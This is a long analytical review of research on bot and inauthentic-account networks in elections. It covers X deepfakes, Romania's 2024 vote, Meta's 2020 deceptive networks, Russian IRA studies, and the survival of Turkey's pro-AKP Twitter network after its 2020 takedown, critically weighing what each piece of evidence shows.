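Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's evidence about the deepfake clips on X. The clips could gain up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, and they received almost no likes or reposts. Bots are the most likely source of nearly all the views, because real viewers would not normally all arrive within an hour, and a few of them would probably react. X could check this against its own records, but outsiders can only judge from the pattern.

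The views came mostly from the operators' own software, so the view counts are a poor measure of how visible the videos were. Bloomberg's evidence, as Meduza reports it, doesn't show that the false views led X to recommend the videos to more people. A high count might still impress a real visitor, or a reporter looking for signs that a video has gone viral.

This makes other large view counts harder to interpret. On 20 October, videos making a baseless accusation against James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, appeared on X. Researchers attributed them to a separate Russian operation called Storm-1516. Meduza reports that one of the posts received more than 1.3 million views. Storm-1516 may have reached a large real audience, or this count may have been inflated too. To tell which, researchers would need to know how quickly the views arrived and how many people reacted.

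### Do campaigns follow the bots?

A message may also become more visible because candidates and journalists start talking about it. A team led by Philip Arceneaux at Miami University in Ohio studied 900,000 tweets from candidates, journalists and other users about the state's 2022 races for governor, the US Senate and 15 US House seats.

Donaldson's *Study: How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (2026) reports that the team concluded bots had influenced what candidates talked about. Campaigns were more likely than the press or the public to follow when bots promoted an issue. Arceneaux said bots had "to a certain extent elbowed the campaigns" into discussing those issues more than they might have wanted.

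The word "elbowed" implies that the bots caused the change, which is hard to establish from tweets alone. If bots start tweeting about crime on Monday and candidates do the same on Tuesday, the bots may have influenced the candidates, but both may have been reacting to a shooting on Sunday. The bots could have tweeted first because software can respond in seconds, while campaign staff might need a day to agree on a statement. The bots could also have been repeating what candidates had said on television the week before, which would not appear in a collection of tweets.

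Researchers can partly address this by accounting for the candidates' earlier tweets and major news events, but they can't adjust for influences they haven't measured, such as private polling or a party's plans for the following week. A sudden takedown would be a better test. If a platform removed the bots promoting one issue but not those promoting another, and candidates then lost interest only in the first, the change would be much harder to explain another way.

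If many of the accounts classified as bots actually belonged to angry voters, the campaigns may have been responding to voters, as campaigns usually do.

The link with the press was weaker, so journalists may have taken up the bots' issues less often than candidates did, at least on Twitter. Candidates who adopt an issue can still bring it to many people, but the study did not measure how many people saw their tweets.

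Donaldson compares the findings to experiments in which conversations with AI chatbots changed some people's choice of candidate. Those experiments tested whether a chatbot could persuade someone who was talking to it, so they don't help show whether bots can make an issue more prominent.

### Romania's annulled election

The most consequential claim about artificial visibility concerns TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu won the first round with about 23% of the vote, although most polls had put his support below 10%. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election.

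Two days before the ruling, President Klaus Iohannis had declassified intelligence documents. They alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts linked to Georgescu's campaign had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 and had done little until then. The documents also alleged that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending.

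TikTok, however, told members of the European Parliament in early December that it had found and removed only small networks aimed at Romanian voters. Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported, citing the country's tax authority, that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for a TikTok influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

If so, some of his visibility was artificial but didn't come from bots. Secretly paying influencers, who have real followers, can bring a candidate a large audience without fake accounts. Snoop's report also makes it harder to attribute the whole campaign to one foreign operation.

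The declassified documents described accounts and payments but did not separate the views the suspicious accounts generated from those Georgescu would have received anyway. The court's ruling doesn't answer this question either, because the judges were deciding whether the election had been fair and lawful, which did not require measuring how TikTok's software had responded to particular accounts. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, said courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

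Cyabra's figure for fake engagement on one of Georgescu's posts doesn't show whether suspicious accounts made his TikTok videos more visible, because that post was on X. To find out, investigators would need TikTok's records of how its software recommended his videos, and to whom, before and after the suspicious accounts became active. The European Commission can demand such records under the Digital Services Act, and it opened formal proceedings against TikTok over the election on 17 December 2024.

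## How many people see these networks, and does it change them?

Appel and colleagues used Meta's viewing logs to count the people who saw posts from 49 deceptive networks that targeted Americans around the 2020 election. No other study has measured the reach of such networks so directly.

Meta removed all 49 networks for misleading people about things like who ran the accounts or how popular their posts were. It classed 13 as attempts to manipulate public debate and 36 as moneymaking schemes, which usually posted about politics to draw people to websites where the operators earned money from clicks. Appel and colleagues did not test which accounts were bots, so some of the networks may not have been automated, and their figures cover only networks that Meta caught.

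### 37 million users

Between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or about 15% of the adults who used Facebook in the United States. On Instagram they reached 3 million, or 2%. Posts from the moneymaking networks reached 27.7 million Facebook users and posts from the political networks reached 15.3 million, with some users seeing both.

Facebook counts a view when a post is on the screen for more than a quarter of a second, so some of the 37 million must have scrolled past without reading. The figure may also count some people twice. Appel and colleagues put the number of active adult users at about 250 million, which is close to the entire voting-age population, even though many Americans don't use Facebook.

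The figure is too low in other ways, because it leaves out undetected networks, data that Meta had not kept, and the comments that networks wrote under other people's posts, which Rally Forge used a lot. Appel and colleagues consider 37 million a likely lower bound.

Most of these people saw very few of the networks' posts. The average Facebook viewer saw 4.76 in nearly eight months, and the typical viewer saw fewer, because a small group saw many. Just 1% of Facebook's active users, or about 7% of those who saw any of the posts, accounted for 55% of all views. On Instagram, 1% of active users accounted for 96% of views, but so few users saw any of the posts that this 1% made up more than half of the audience.

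Appel and colleagues also had data on what appeared in volunteers' feeds. Among volunteers who saw posts from a deceptive network in the 41 days before the election, those posts made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they saw on Facebook. Even at the 99th percentile, the share was 3%.

The people the networks reached tended to be older and more conservative than other Facebook users. They also spent more time on the site and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. This was true for both the political and the moneymaking networks.

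Three of the 49 networks account for over 70% of everyone who saw any of them on either platform, allowing for overlap. Rally Forge reached 13.4 million Facebook users, a group in Kosovo reached 10.5 million, and another moneymaking network reached 9.7 million. Eight networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. None of the five networks that Meta traced to Russia reached 30,000 users.

### How Rally Forge reached 13 million people

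Rally Forge was working on behalf of Turning Point USA, a pro-Trump youth organisation. Its own accounts reached only about 1.3 million Facebook users directly. But people, Pages and groups outside the network reshared its posts millions of times, and those reshares reached 13 million users. About 900,000 users saw its posts both ways, so the total is:

1.3 million (directly) + 13.0 million (through reshares) − 0.9 million (both) = 13.4 million

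About 12.1 million of these users, or nine in ten, saw Rally Forge's posts only because somebody outside the network had passed them on.

Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw the networks' posts reshared one. That is still about two million people, whose friends might then see the post and reshare it too.

Meta told the researchers little about how it separates a network's members from outsiders. If it mistook some of Rally Forge's own accounts for outsiders, ordinary users played a smaller part than these figures suggest. But the same pattern appears in most of the networks that reached large audiences, and such mistakes could explain it only if Meta had missed a great many accounts.

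The Kosovo group had a hijacked comedy Page and six fake user accounts, which posted memes and links to websites that copied Fox News. The group reached 3.6 million people directly, probably largely because the Page already had an audience, and 7.7 million through reshares.

Some networks reached large audiences with little help from outside users. One moneymaking network reached more than 2.2 million Facebook users almost entirely through its own accounts. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, a network run from Mexico and Venezuela directly reached 2.8 million users, about 95% of everyone on Instagram who saw any of the networks. Operators can also pay to reach people, as Rally Forge did when it spent about $1.15 million on Facebook adverts, though perhaps over a longer period than the study covered.

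Appel and colleagues could partly test how much feed design affected exposure to the deceptive networks, because other experiments in the same project had randomly assigned some volunteers a feed without reshares and others a chronological feed. Both groups saw less content from the networks, but they also used Facebook less. Too few of them had seen any network posts to tell whether exposure to those posts fell more than exposure to everything else.

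Jennifer Pan, one of the study's lead researchers, suggests that people may reshare such posts because they agree with them and think they are genuine. She asks in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?* whether people would still reshare them if they knew that the sender only wanted their clicks. The study can't answer this because its logs show reshares but not people's reasons for them.

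### More accounts, fewer likes

The Kosovo group reached 10.5 million people with seven accounts and Pages, so the number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its audience. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022) examined Twitter's archive of posts from six networks it removed before the 2022 midterms. Those networks also suggest that account numbers are a poor guide to audience, although outsiders could see only likes and retweets, not views.

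The largest of the six had 1,872 accounts and mostly praised China. Its few posts about elections drew little engagement. A network of only 16 accounts, which Twitter's data linked to Iran and possibly Israel, received 1.36 million likes on 24,579 tweets, or about 55 per tweet. Some of its accounts posed as American liberals and joined "follow-back" circles, in which activists follow one another to build their audiences. One account had 24,319 followers, and its most popular tweet, about Ukraine's president refusing to leave the country, got 29,120 likes.

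Across all six networks, 84% of the tweets got no likes. This figure slightly understates the networks' success because it includes retweets, and a like on a retweet goes to the original tweet. One account made more than 300 retweets a day for about two months, adding some 20,000 posts that were unlikely to get likes of their own. Most of the networks' posts probably still drew little response, but the 84% figure doesn't show exactly how many of their original tweets got no likes.

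The Chinese bot farm that X disclosed in August 2026 seems to have had an even wider gap between size and audience. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that X flagged only 200 of the roughly 200,000 accounts for posts about American AI and energy policy. DiResta points out that X did not say what the rest were doing, how much engagement the 200 received, or whether they belonged to a dedicated campaign or a much larger spam operation.

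OpenAI had described what looks like part of the same operation in June, nearly three months earlier. DiResta says OpenAI linked the operators to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. OpenAI knew how the operators had used ChatGPT, and Darren Linvill searched X's public posts. Neither found any sign of a real audience.

These two checks used different evidence and reached the same conclusion, which makes it more convincing. Some people may still have seen the posts. The view counts X displays don't show how many views came from the rest of the bot farm. X could settle this by publishing how many real users saw posts from the 200 accounts.

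Elaborate operations can also fail to find an audience. OpenAI also traced a Russian campaign that built a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. The campaign appears to have reached relatively few people.

### Where the 4.7 million views come from

In 2025, a network of pro-Republican accounts on X reportedly collected 4.7 million views. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* attributes the figure to the Bot Blocker Project, also known as Antibot4Navalny. The project studied more than 1,360 fake accounts that had spent ten months promoting the Trump administration, Elon Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. A quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, too fast for a person to type.

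Clemson researchers and Alethea, a company that investigates online manipulation, had detected the network first. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts that posted only replies. Together they averaged 390 replies a day over 90 days. In a later post, Alethea said this was the same network Antibot4Navalny had studied.

The newer network is probably not just the 686-account network that Linvill and Warren described in September 2024, although both supported Republicans by replying to other people's posts. Around 80% of its accounts date from September or October 2024. The older network had been growing steadily since early that year, so most of its accounts must have existed by September. The same operator could still have run both.

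The Insider says the network "received 123,000 replies" and puts its views at 4.7 million. The network probably posted those replies itself, in which case they don't show how much conversation it provoked among other users. Dividing 4.7 million by 123,000 gives 38 views per reply, in line with the several dozen that Linvill and Warren reported for a typical reply from the older network. Alethea's rate of 390 posts a day would also produce about 117,000 posts in ten months, though Alethea counted only 400 of the accounts.

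The number of people behind those views is unknown. If each viewer saw as many posts as the average Facebook viewer in 2020 (4.76), the 4.7 million views would have come from about a million people. At the Instagram average of 23.4, they would have come from about 200,000. Some views may not have come from people, since Russian operators were inflating view counts on X in 2026, according to Political Wire.

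Nearly half of the newer network's posts received likes or comments, a much better response than the older network got. Some of those reactions could have come from the network's own accounts. Linvill doubts that engagement was the aim. "They're there to just be occasionally seen in those replies," he told NBC News, according to Futurism.

The figures for these networks are hard to compare because they count different things:

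| Network | Platform and period | Size | Recorded audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo group | Facebook, 2020 | One Page and six user accounts | 10.5 million users |
| "Follow-back" network | Twitter, 2022 | 16 accounts | 1.36 million likes |
| Linvill and Warren's reply network | X, 2024 | At least 686 accounts | 3,131 likes |
| Antibot4Navalny's reply network | X, 2024–25 | More than 1,360 accounts | 4.7 million views |
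| Chinese accounts posting about AI and energy | X, 2026 | About 200 accounts | No engagement for at least 59 of them |

Only the first row measures reach.

### Did anyone change their mind?

Appel and colleagues looked for effects among nearly 73,000 Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take surveys and share data about their activity. They limited this analysis to networks whose posts at least 500 participants had seen in the six weeks before the election. Only two qualified, the Kosovo group and another moneymaking network, from North Macedonia. Rally Forge, the network with the largest audience, did not qualify, so the analysis can't show whether it changed anyone's views.

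The researchers measured how well participants could tell true information from false, whether they believed the election was legitimate, and how often they clicked on partisan news on Facebook. In a simple comparison, participants who had seen or engaged with the networks' posts were worse at telling true from false and tended to click on more partisan news.

But those participants already differed from the others. For example, people who distrusted the media and approved of Donald Trump were more likely both to click on the North Macedonian posts and to doubt the election. They might have doubted it just as much if the network had never existed.

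To deal with this, Appel and colleagues gave some of the other participants more weight than others, so that the two groups matched on average on traits such as age, politics, trust in the media and earlier clicks on partisan news. Most of the differences in outcomes then largely disappeared. For people who had seen the Kosovo group's posts, the remaining difference in telling true from false was −0.022 on the study's scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.005. The interval includes zero, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

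Two of the twelve adjusted comparisons were still statistically significant. People who had engaged with the Kosovo posts clicked on slightly more partisan news afterwards, and those who had engaged with the North Macedonian posts had slightly more faith in the election, the opposite of what most people would fear. Neither finding is very persuasive, because if the twelve comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result almost half the time.

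Appel and colleagues warn against concluding either that the networks had an effect or that they had none. They matched people only on what they had measured, and their checks showed that an unmeasured difference between the groups could easily change the results. Such a difference can also hide a real effect. For example, the posts might have reduced faith in elections among people who would otherwise have had more of it than their matches, in which case the two groups could look the same.

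The volunteers also differed from the networks' usual audience, which was mostly older and more conservative. Only 7% of the volunteers were 65 or older, compared with 13% of adult Facebook users, and 52% leaned Democratic.

### Russian accounts on Twitter

Two earlier studies examined the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. Both surveyed the same people more than once and looked for changes in their answers. This is better than comparing different people at one moment, because researchers won't mistake someone who has always voted Republican for someone the accounts persuaded.

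Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign*, linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The same users had far more posts in their feeds from American news organisations and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

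Eady and colleagues had no viewing logs for this study, so they could tell which Russian posts could have appeared in a person's feed, but not whether the person had opened Twitter in time to see them. Counting people as exposed when they saw nothing would tend to make any real effect look smaller.

Bail and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact*, used non-public data from Twitter to identify which of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats had interacted with the Russian accounts. They found that these interactions had no substantial effect over a month on any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The participants who interacted with the accounts were mostly heavy Twitter users who had a strong interest in politics and already moved in like-minded circles. Bail and colleagues suggest the accounts may have failed to deepen divisions because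 they mainly reached people who were already polarised.

Because that study began a year after the 2016 election, it can't show whether the accounts influenced the result. Following people over time can also mislead, because someone who becomes more interested in politics as an election approaches may both see more political accounts and become more partisan, even if the accounts have no effect on them.

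Random assignment would solve that problem, and one of the experiments on Facebook feeds comes fairly close. For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from randomly chosen users' feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw less political news, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. Since reshares supplied most of the audience for Rally Forge and the Kosovo group, this is some evidence that these networks' posts didn't greatly change the average viewer's opinions. The evidence is indirect because the experiment removed every reshare, including accurate news, and deceptive networks supplied only a tiny part of what people saw.

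### What a null result can rule out

A null result means the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. How much we can learn from it depends on how small an effect they could have detected.

The Kosovo analysis included 3,761 participants who had seen the group's posts. Even with a perfectly matched comparison group of unlimited size, a survey of how that many exposed people voted would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points either way if the vote was close to even. It would probably miss the effect of a network that changed the votes of one viewer in a hundred, which would be 134,000 people in an audience the size of Rally Forge's.

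Researchers would need about 960,000 exposed respondents to reduce the margin of error to a tenth of a point. They would need fewer if they asked the same people before and after, because most people don't change their vote, but effects this small would still be very hard to detect.

That doesn't make such an effect likely. It would be remarkable if a handful of posts among thousands changed the votes of one viewer in a hundred, especially when most viewers already agreed with them. But a null result can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a very close election.

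The studies make large effects unlikely for the people and outcomes they measured. They are good evidence that Russian tweets did not convert large numbers of American Twitter users in 2016, but much weaker evidence about Facebook that year. The Internet Research Agency's posts there had a potential audience of 126 million over two years, according to a Senate committee's report. That figure can't be compared with the 37 million in 2020, because it estimates how many people might have seen the posts, and over a much longer period.

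An average can also hide opposing effects. The roughly 140 accounts Alethea found in the pro-Republican network split after the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" from the Epstein files. Some defended the decision, while others attacked Trump and his attorney general. If readers adopted the views of whichever accounts they saw, some would move towards the administration and others away from it, and a survey might find no change on average.

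Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't will also miss any effect that both groups share. If a television programme repeats a network's false story, people who never use social media may believe it too. Both groups could then change by the same amount, and the study would find no effect.

A survey about opinions can miss people who become more certain of an opinion they already hold. Appel and colleagues say future research should look at this, and at whether networks change people's impressions of public opinion.

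### False majorities

Linvill and Warren think the 686-account network was meant to change those impressions. Its accounts rarely posted outright lies. They mostly posted opinions, apparently to make a candidate or cause look more popular than it was.

A few fake replies can make a minority view look like the majority view in a single conversation. Suppose 15 real people reply to a senator's post, seven in support and eight against. If five fake accounts add supportive replies, 12 of the 20 replies, or 60%, are supportive. An opponent reading them might then decide that their side is outnumbered and keep quiet. If enough opponents do that, the false majority starts to look real, even though nobody has changed their mind. A fake trending hashtag could have a similar effect on a larger scale.

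Many posts from the accounts Alethea described opened with phrases like "As a conservative" or named the state where the writer supposedly lived. Alethea suggests that the operators wanted readers to think that people like them shared the accounts' views. But the accounts were not very consistent. One praised the television presenter Rachel Maddow in one post and criticised her in another, which would make it less convincing to anyone who looked at its history.

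Neither report measured whether the fake replies gave readers a false idea of public opinion. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen people the same thread with or without the fake replies, then asking how popular they think the senator is. Even if the replies changed people's estimates, the experiment would not show how often people see enough of them outside the study, where a typical reply gets only a few dozen views.

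### Harassment and attention from the right people

Harassment can do harm even if hardly anyone but the target sees it. If 500 accounts each send one insult to the same person, that person may stop posting or avoid a subject without having been persuaded of anything. The Insider lists people the pro-Republican network attacked, including the former congresswoman Liz Cheney, the journalist George Stephanopoulos and Juan Merchan, the judge in Trump's hush-money trial.

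The harm is plausible, but these reports don't measure it. The Insider gives no evidence of how these people reacted or whether they saw the posts. Public figures also receive plenty of abuse from real people, so it would be hard to show that a particular network caused one of them to withdraw.

A network can also gain influence by getting the attention of a few well-placed people. One of the smallest networks in the 2022 archive had five accounts, which Twitter's data linked to Iran. One account, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group and had 2,244 followers. John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, was among those who replied to thank it for its support. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook. Real campaign groups listed it as a partner, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets.

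DiResta and colleagues describe most of the candidates' replies as routine, and there is no sign that the account changed anyone's policies. But the replies gave it a form of public recognition that its number of likes doesn't measure. The Ohio study that Donaldson reports suggests a more consequential effect, in which candidates take up the issues that bots promote, although it is hard to show that the bots caused this.

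People can also be affected by hearing about a network whose posts they never saw. Almost nobody read the 200 Chinese accounts, but DiResta worries that politicians will use them as an excuse to dismiss Americans who object to data centres for their own reasons. A resident who complains about rising electricity bills could then find it harder to get a hearing. DiResta thinks some people on the left made the same mistake about "Russian bots" after 2016.

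## Did Turkey's pro-government network survive Twitter's 2020 takedown?

Parts of the network survived, but nobody has shown how much of it came back or whether it kept its audience. On 11 June 2020, Twitter (2020) announced that it had removed 7,340 accounts, which it linked to the youth wing of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP). In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2023) later looked for newer accounts that seemed to be continuing the same work.

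### What Twitter removed

Twitter said the accounts were a mix of fake and hacked ones that amplified pro-AKP messages. It said that technical signals pointed to the party's youth wing, but didn't explain in its announcement what those signals were. Turkey's Directorate of Communications denied that the accounts were fake or centrally controlled, and called Twitter's evidence unscientific and politically motivated.

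Twitter had given the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory eight days before the announcement. Grossman, Akis and colleagues (2020), in *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts*, found clear signs of organisation. Forty-eight accounts, all created on one day in October 2014, posted identical poetic praise of Erdoğan. Dozens of other accounts belonged to "retweet rings", whose members amplified the same politicians and supporters. In a ring called AK Hilal, 17 accounts posted 128,257 tweets, 98.6% of them retweets. The ring had numbered groups, some with their own president.

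Some of the other accounts apparently belonged to leaders of local AKP branches, and two impersonated Elon Musk to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Twitter also suspended some accounts linked to critics of the government because hackers kept trying to take them over. Only a small minority of the tweets appear to have come from automated posting software, so most of this activity may not have come from bots.

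Most of the network had gone silent long before Twitter announced the takedown in June 2020. According to Merhi and colleagues, 6,270 of the accounts had tweeted at least once, but only 1,426 of them tweeted in 2020, and all but four of those stopped in January. Another 2,143 last tweeted in 2019 and 1,239 in 2018. Merhi and colleagues think Twitter suspended the accounts around the time of their last tweets, which would make the takedown less sudden than the announcement suggests, although some owners may simply have stopped posting. Some operators also had experience replacing accounts, since 27 of the removed accounts described themselves as replacements for suspended ones.

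Twitter didn't remove everything. Some accounts in another ring, AK Davam, were still online when Grossman and colleagues published their report on the day Twitter announced the takedown. Whoever had run one batch of fake personas also seemed to have opened a new account that month.

### From 13 accounts to 7,973

Merhi and colleagues started with 13 hand-picked live accounts that had exchanged retweets and mentions with the removed ones and posted similar slogans and images. In December 2020, the researchers collected these accounts' followers and the accounts they followed. They left out Erdoğan and everyone he followed, 96 accounts in all, most of them verified politicians or organisations. They also left out accounts created before 2020, because they wanted to study the response to the takedown. This left 7,973 accounts.

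That number is close to 7,340, but the operators didn't necessarily replace their accounts one for one. Merhi and colleagues point out that starting from other accounts would have produced a different collection.

Following a partisan account is also very weak evidence of working for it, so the collection probably includes many real AKP supporters. Merhi and colleagues say they do not claim every account belonged to the operation.

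Because the collection only included accounts created in 2020, it may also have missed older accounts that operators had kept in reserve as replacements. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* found signs of this practice among accounts that pushed fake trends in Turkey. Of those still on Twitter in February 2023, 65% made their first known attack more than a year after they were created. If the AKP network's operators did the same, the collection would have missed many of their replacements.

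### What a suspension proves

By 6 December 2021, Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the 7,973 accounts, or 31%. Merhi and colleagues treat the suspended accounts as likely members of the operation because Twitter had independently decided to suspend them.

But Twitter also suspended accounts because hackers had taken them over or because their owners had abused somebody. A genuine supporter who threatened an opposition politician could therefore end up among the 2,454. *Down the bot hole* (2020) examined 38,000 suspended accounts from Twitter discussion before the 2018 US midterm elections and found that their bot scores varied widely, with many not looking highly automated. Researchers therefore can't tell what kind of account they are looking at from its suspension alone.

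We also don't know how unusual a suspension rate of 31% was, because Merhi and colleagues did not measure the rate among other Turkish political accounts opened in 2020. A rate of 31% would be strong evidence that something was wrong with this group if the rate among those other accounts was 5%, but the difference would mean much less if it was 25%, since new accounts that constantly argue about politics may often be suspended.

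The accounts that Twitter did not remove could still have belonged to the operation. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns* found that 59% of its known fake-trend accounts still existed in February 2023, and that accounts that had taken part in many attacks were no more likely to have disappeared than those seen in only one.

### Contact between old and new accounts

The two sets of accounts overlapped for only about a month, because almost all of the old accounts had stopped tweeting by the end of January 2020 and the new ones did not exist before that year. During that month, old accounts interacted with new ones 530 times, including 455 retweets and 72 "follow trains", tweets that list several accounts and ask people to follow them. Merhi and colleagues suggest that the operators were moving to new accounts, either because Twitter was already suspending the old ones or because they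 expected it to.

Only 40 of the new accounts, about 0.5% of the collection, appear in the January network. The 530 interactions are therefore evidence about a few dozen accounts and very little evidence about the other 7,900. Many of those had probably not been opened by then, so their absence doesn't show that they had no connection to the operation.

Even those 40 accounts could have belonged to real supporters. Follow trains help people with the same politics find one another, so a supporter who joined Twitter in January 2020 might soon have appeared in one. Twitter later suspended 13 of the 40, or about 33%, almost the same rate as for the whole collection. We might expect a higher rate if direct contact with the old network were a good sign of belonging to it, but 40 accounts are too few to be sure.

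### What the text classifier recognised

Merhi and colleagues also trained a language model to distinguish the removed accounts from ordinary Turkish-speaking users by their tweets. When they applied it to the new accounts, it classified 1,648 of the 2,093 that had tweeted and were later suspended (79%) as linked to the Turkish state.

The results for other accounts weaken this evidence of continuity. The figure below for ordinary users is calculated from the classifier's precision of 0.645.

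| Accounts that had tweeted | Number | Share classified as state-linked |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts that Twitter later suspended | 2,093 | 79% |
| New accounts that Twitter had not suspended | 5,409 | 77% |
| Ordinary Turkish-speaking users | 3,000 | About 30% |

The classifier hardly distinguished between suspended and unsuspended accounts. Nearly the whole collection may have belonged to the operation, and Twitter had caught only a third of it. Or the classifier may have been detecting enthusiasm for Erdoğan, which followers of 13 pro-Erdoğan accounts would probably show whether or not anyone directed them.

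The choice of comparison accounts makes it impossible to tell which is right. Merhi and colleagues found their ordinary users by searching for common Turkish words, so most were probably not AKP campaigners. A more informative test would have used accounts that the researchers knew belonged to real party members. If the classifier had left most of those unflagged and still flagged 79% of the suspended accounts, it would have been detecting more than political opinion.

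Merhi and colleagues then trained the model further on the 1,105 accounts that Twitter had suspended by February 2021, and tested it on accounts suspended later. Precision rose to 0.866 and recall was 0.745. But the comparison group was again random Turkish speakers, so the test has the same weakness.

The old and new accounts also tweeted about different topics. The leading topics in the old tweets were finance, prison and agriculture, which probably came from campaigns that Grossman and colleagues described. Those campaigns asked the government to cancel interest on scholarships for study abroad, change a law that imposed prison sentences for bookkeeping irregularities, and appoint 5,000 food engineers. Among the new accounts that Twitter suspended, the leading topics were society and politics, "national accounts", and Turkish cities and names.

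Merhi and colleagues think the change in topics may explain why the classifier did worse on the new accounts. The change may also mean that the people behind the policy campaigns did not return, or that the researchers reached a different part of the network by starting from those 13 accounts. Grossman and colleagues were never sure that the same people ran the policy campaigns and the rest of the operation.

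### 169 probable replacements

More specific evidence comes from pairs of accounts that seem to have had the same owner. Merhi and colleagues matched each removed account to the new account with the most similar username. They scored similarity as twice the number of characters the two names share in the same order, divided by the names' combined length, so identical names score 1.

They accepted a pair as an original and its replacement if the names scored above 0.9. They also accepted pairs that scored above 0.6 if the profile descriptions were similar, the display names were very similar, or the accounts had interacted with at least two of the same people. This gave 169 pairs.

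In some of these pairs, the two accounts are very unlikely to have belonged to strangers. In one, the new username is the old one plus an underscore and two digits, the display names are identical, and the two accounts had interacted with 16 of the same people.

But the rules also allow much weaker matches. Two imaginary users called mehmet_yilmaz and mehmet_kaya share nine characters in order, and their names have 24 characters in total, so their score is 2 × 9 ÷ 24 = 0.75. If both had retweeted Erdoğan and the AKP's official account, they could count as the same person. Interactions like these are common among AKP supporters. The removed accounts alone mentioned or retweeted Erdoğan 1.7 million times, according to Grossman and colleagues.

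Such coincidences can't have been very common, since only 2.3% of the removed accounts had a match. Merhi and colleagues could have estimated their number by running the same search on several thousand AKP supporters with no connection to the network. If that search had found ten pairs, most of the 169 matches would probably be real replacements, but if it had found 150, few would be.

The true number of replacements could also be much higher than 169, because the method finds people who want their old followers to recognise them and could miss operators who chose completely different names to avoid another suspension.

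### Spare accounts and open groups

Many of the accounts made no secret of how they worked. Merhi and colleagues identified four roles, mostly from what users wrote in their own profiles:

| Role | What the account was for | Removed accounts | New accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Original posts, and some amplification | 23 | 34 |
| Retweet | Amplifying the owner's posts and other people's | 92 | 59 |
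| Backup | A spare in case Twitter suspended the main account | 68 | 112 |
| Replacement | Taking over from a suspended account | 27 | 47 |

One user listed a main account and two retweet accounts in a single profile. Accounts mostly behaved as their labels suggest. Among the new accounts, retweets made up 95% of posts by retweet accounts, 86% of posts by backup accounts and 47% of posts by main accounts.

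A backup account is good evidence that its owner expected to be suspended. Some owners of replacement accounts were defiant. One profile read, in translation, "I came back. You won't be able to silence it."

These labels show that individual users prepared for suspension, but not that a central organiser planned for the whole network to survive. Only about 3% of the accounts in either set declared one of the four roles. An enthusiastic supporter who had lost an account before might open a spare one without instructions.

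The groups are better evidence that some of the organisation survived. Merhi and colleagues found nine groups among the new accounts, structured like the retweet rings in the Stanford report. Members wrote nearly identical profiles and put the same emoji beside the group's name. One group, Enderun, had ten accounts in the old set and ten in the new. Enderun almost certainly survived the loss of its earlier accounts, because a group's name, symbols and way of working are unlikely to reappear by chance.

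The new accounts also included 214 that called themselves "national accounts" or used related hashtags, compared with six in the old set. The 214 accounts promised to follow and retweet one another in support of the government. One of their hashtags appeared in 54,526 tweets, more than any other in the new collection. Merhi and colleagues suspect that the operators used this campaign to draw ordinary citizens into posting pro-government messages. If so, takedowns would be less effective against the network, because Twitter can suspend fake accounts but has no good reason to suspend willing supporters who post under their own names.

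### Was there a hidden backbone?

Merhi and colleagues go further and argue that the operators built their network to withstand a mass suspension. They think openly labelled accounts attracted attention, while more discreet accounts held the network together when Twitter removed the visible ones.

To test this, they mapped a network of the accounts in the two collections that had interacted with at least one other. It had 11,551 accounts and 609,459 links, each from one account to another it had retweeted, mentioned, replied to or quoted. They classed 915 accounts as openly labelled. These included the declared roles, the groups, the national accounts, the matched replacements and even accounts whose profiles asked others not to add them to groups. They then simulated removing the 915 and measured what was left of the network.

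One of their measures was density, the share of all possible links that actually exist. Every account can have a link to every account except itself, so:

density = links ÷ (accounts × (accounts − 1))

For the full network, this is 609,459 ÷ (11,551 × 11,550) = 0.0046, which Merhi and colleagues round to 0.005. They also measured average path length, the average number of links needed to get from one account to another.

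| Network | Accounts | Links | Density | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 11,551 | 609,459 | 0.0046 | 3.53 |
| Without the openly labelled accounts | 10,636 | 474,833 | 0.0042 | 3.63 |
| Only the openly labelled accounts | 915 | 9,877 | 0.0118 | 3.34 |

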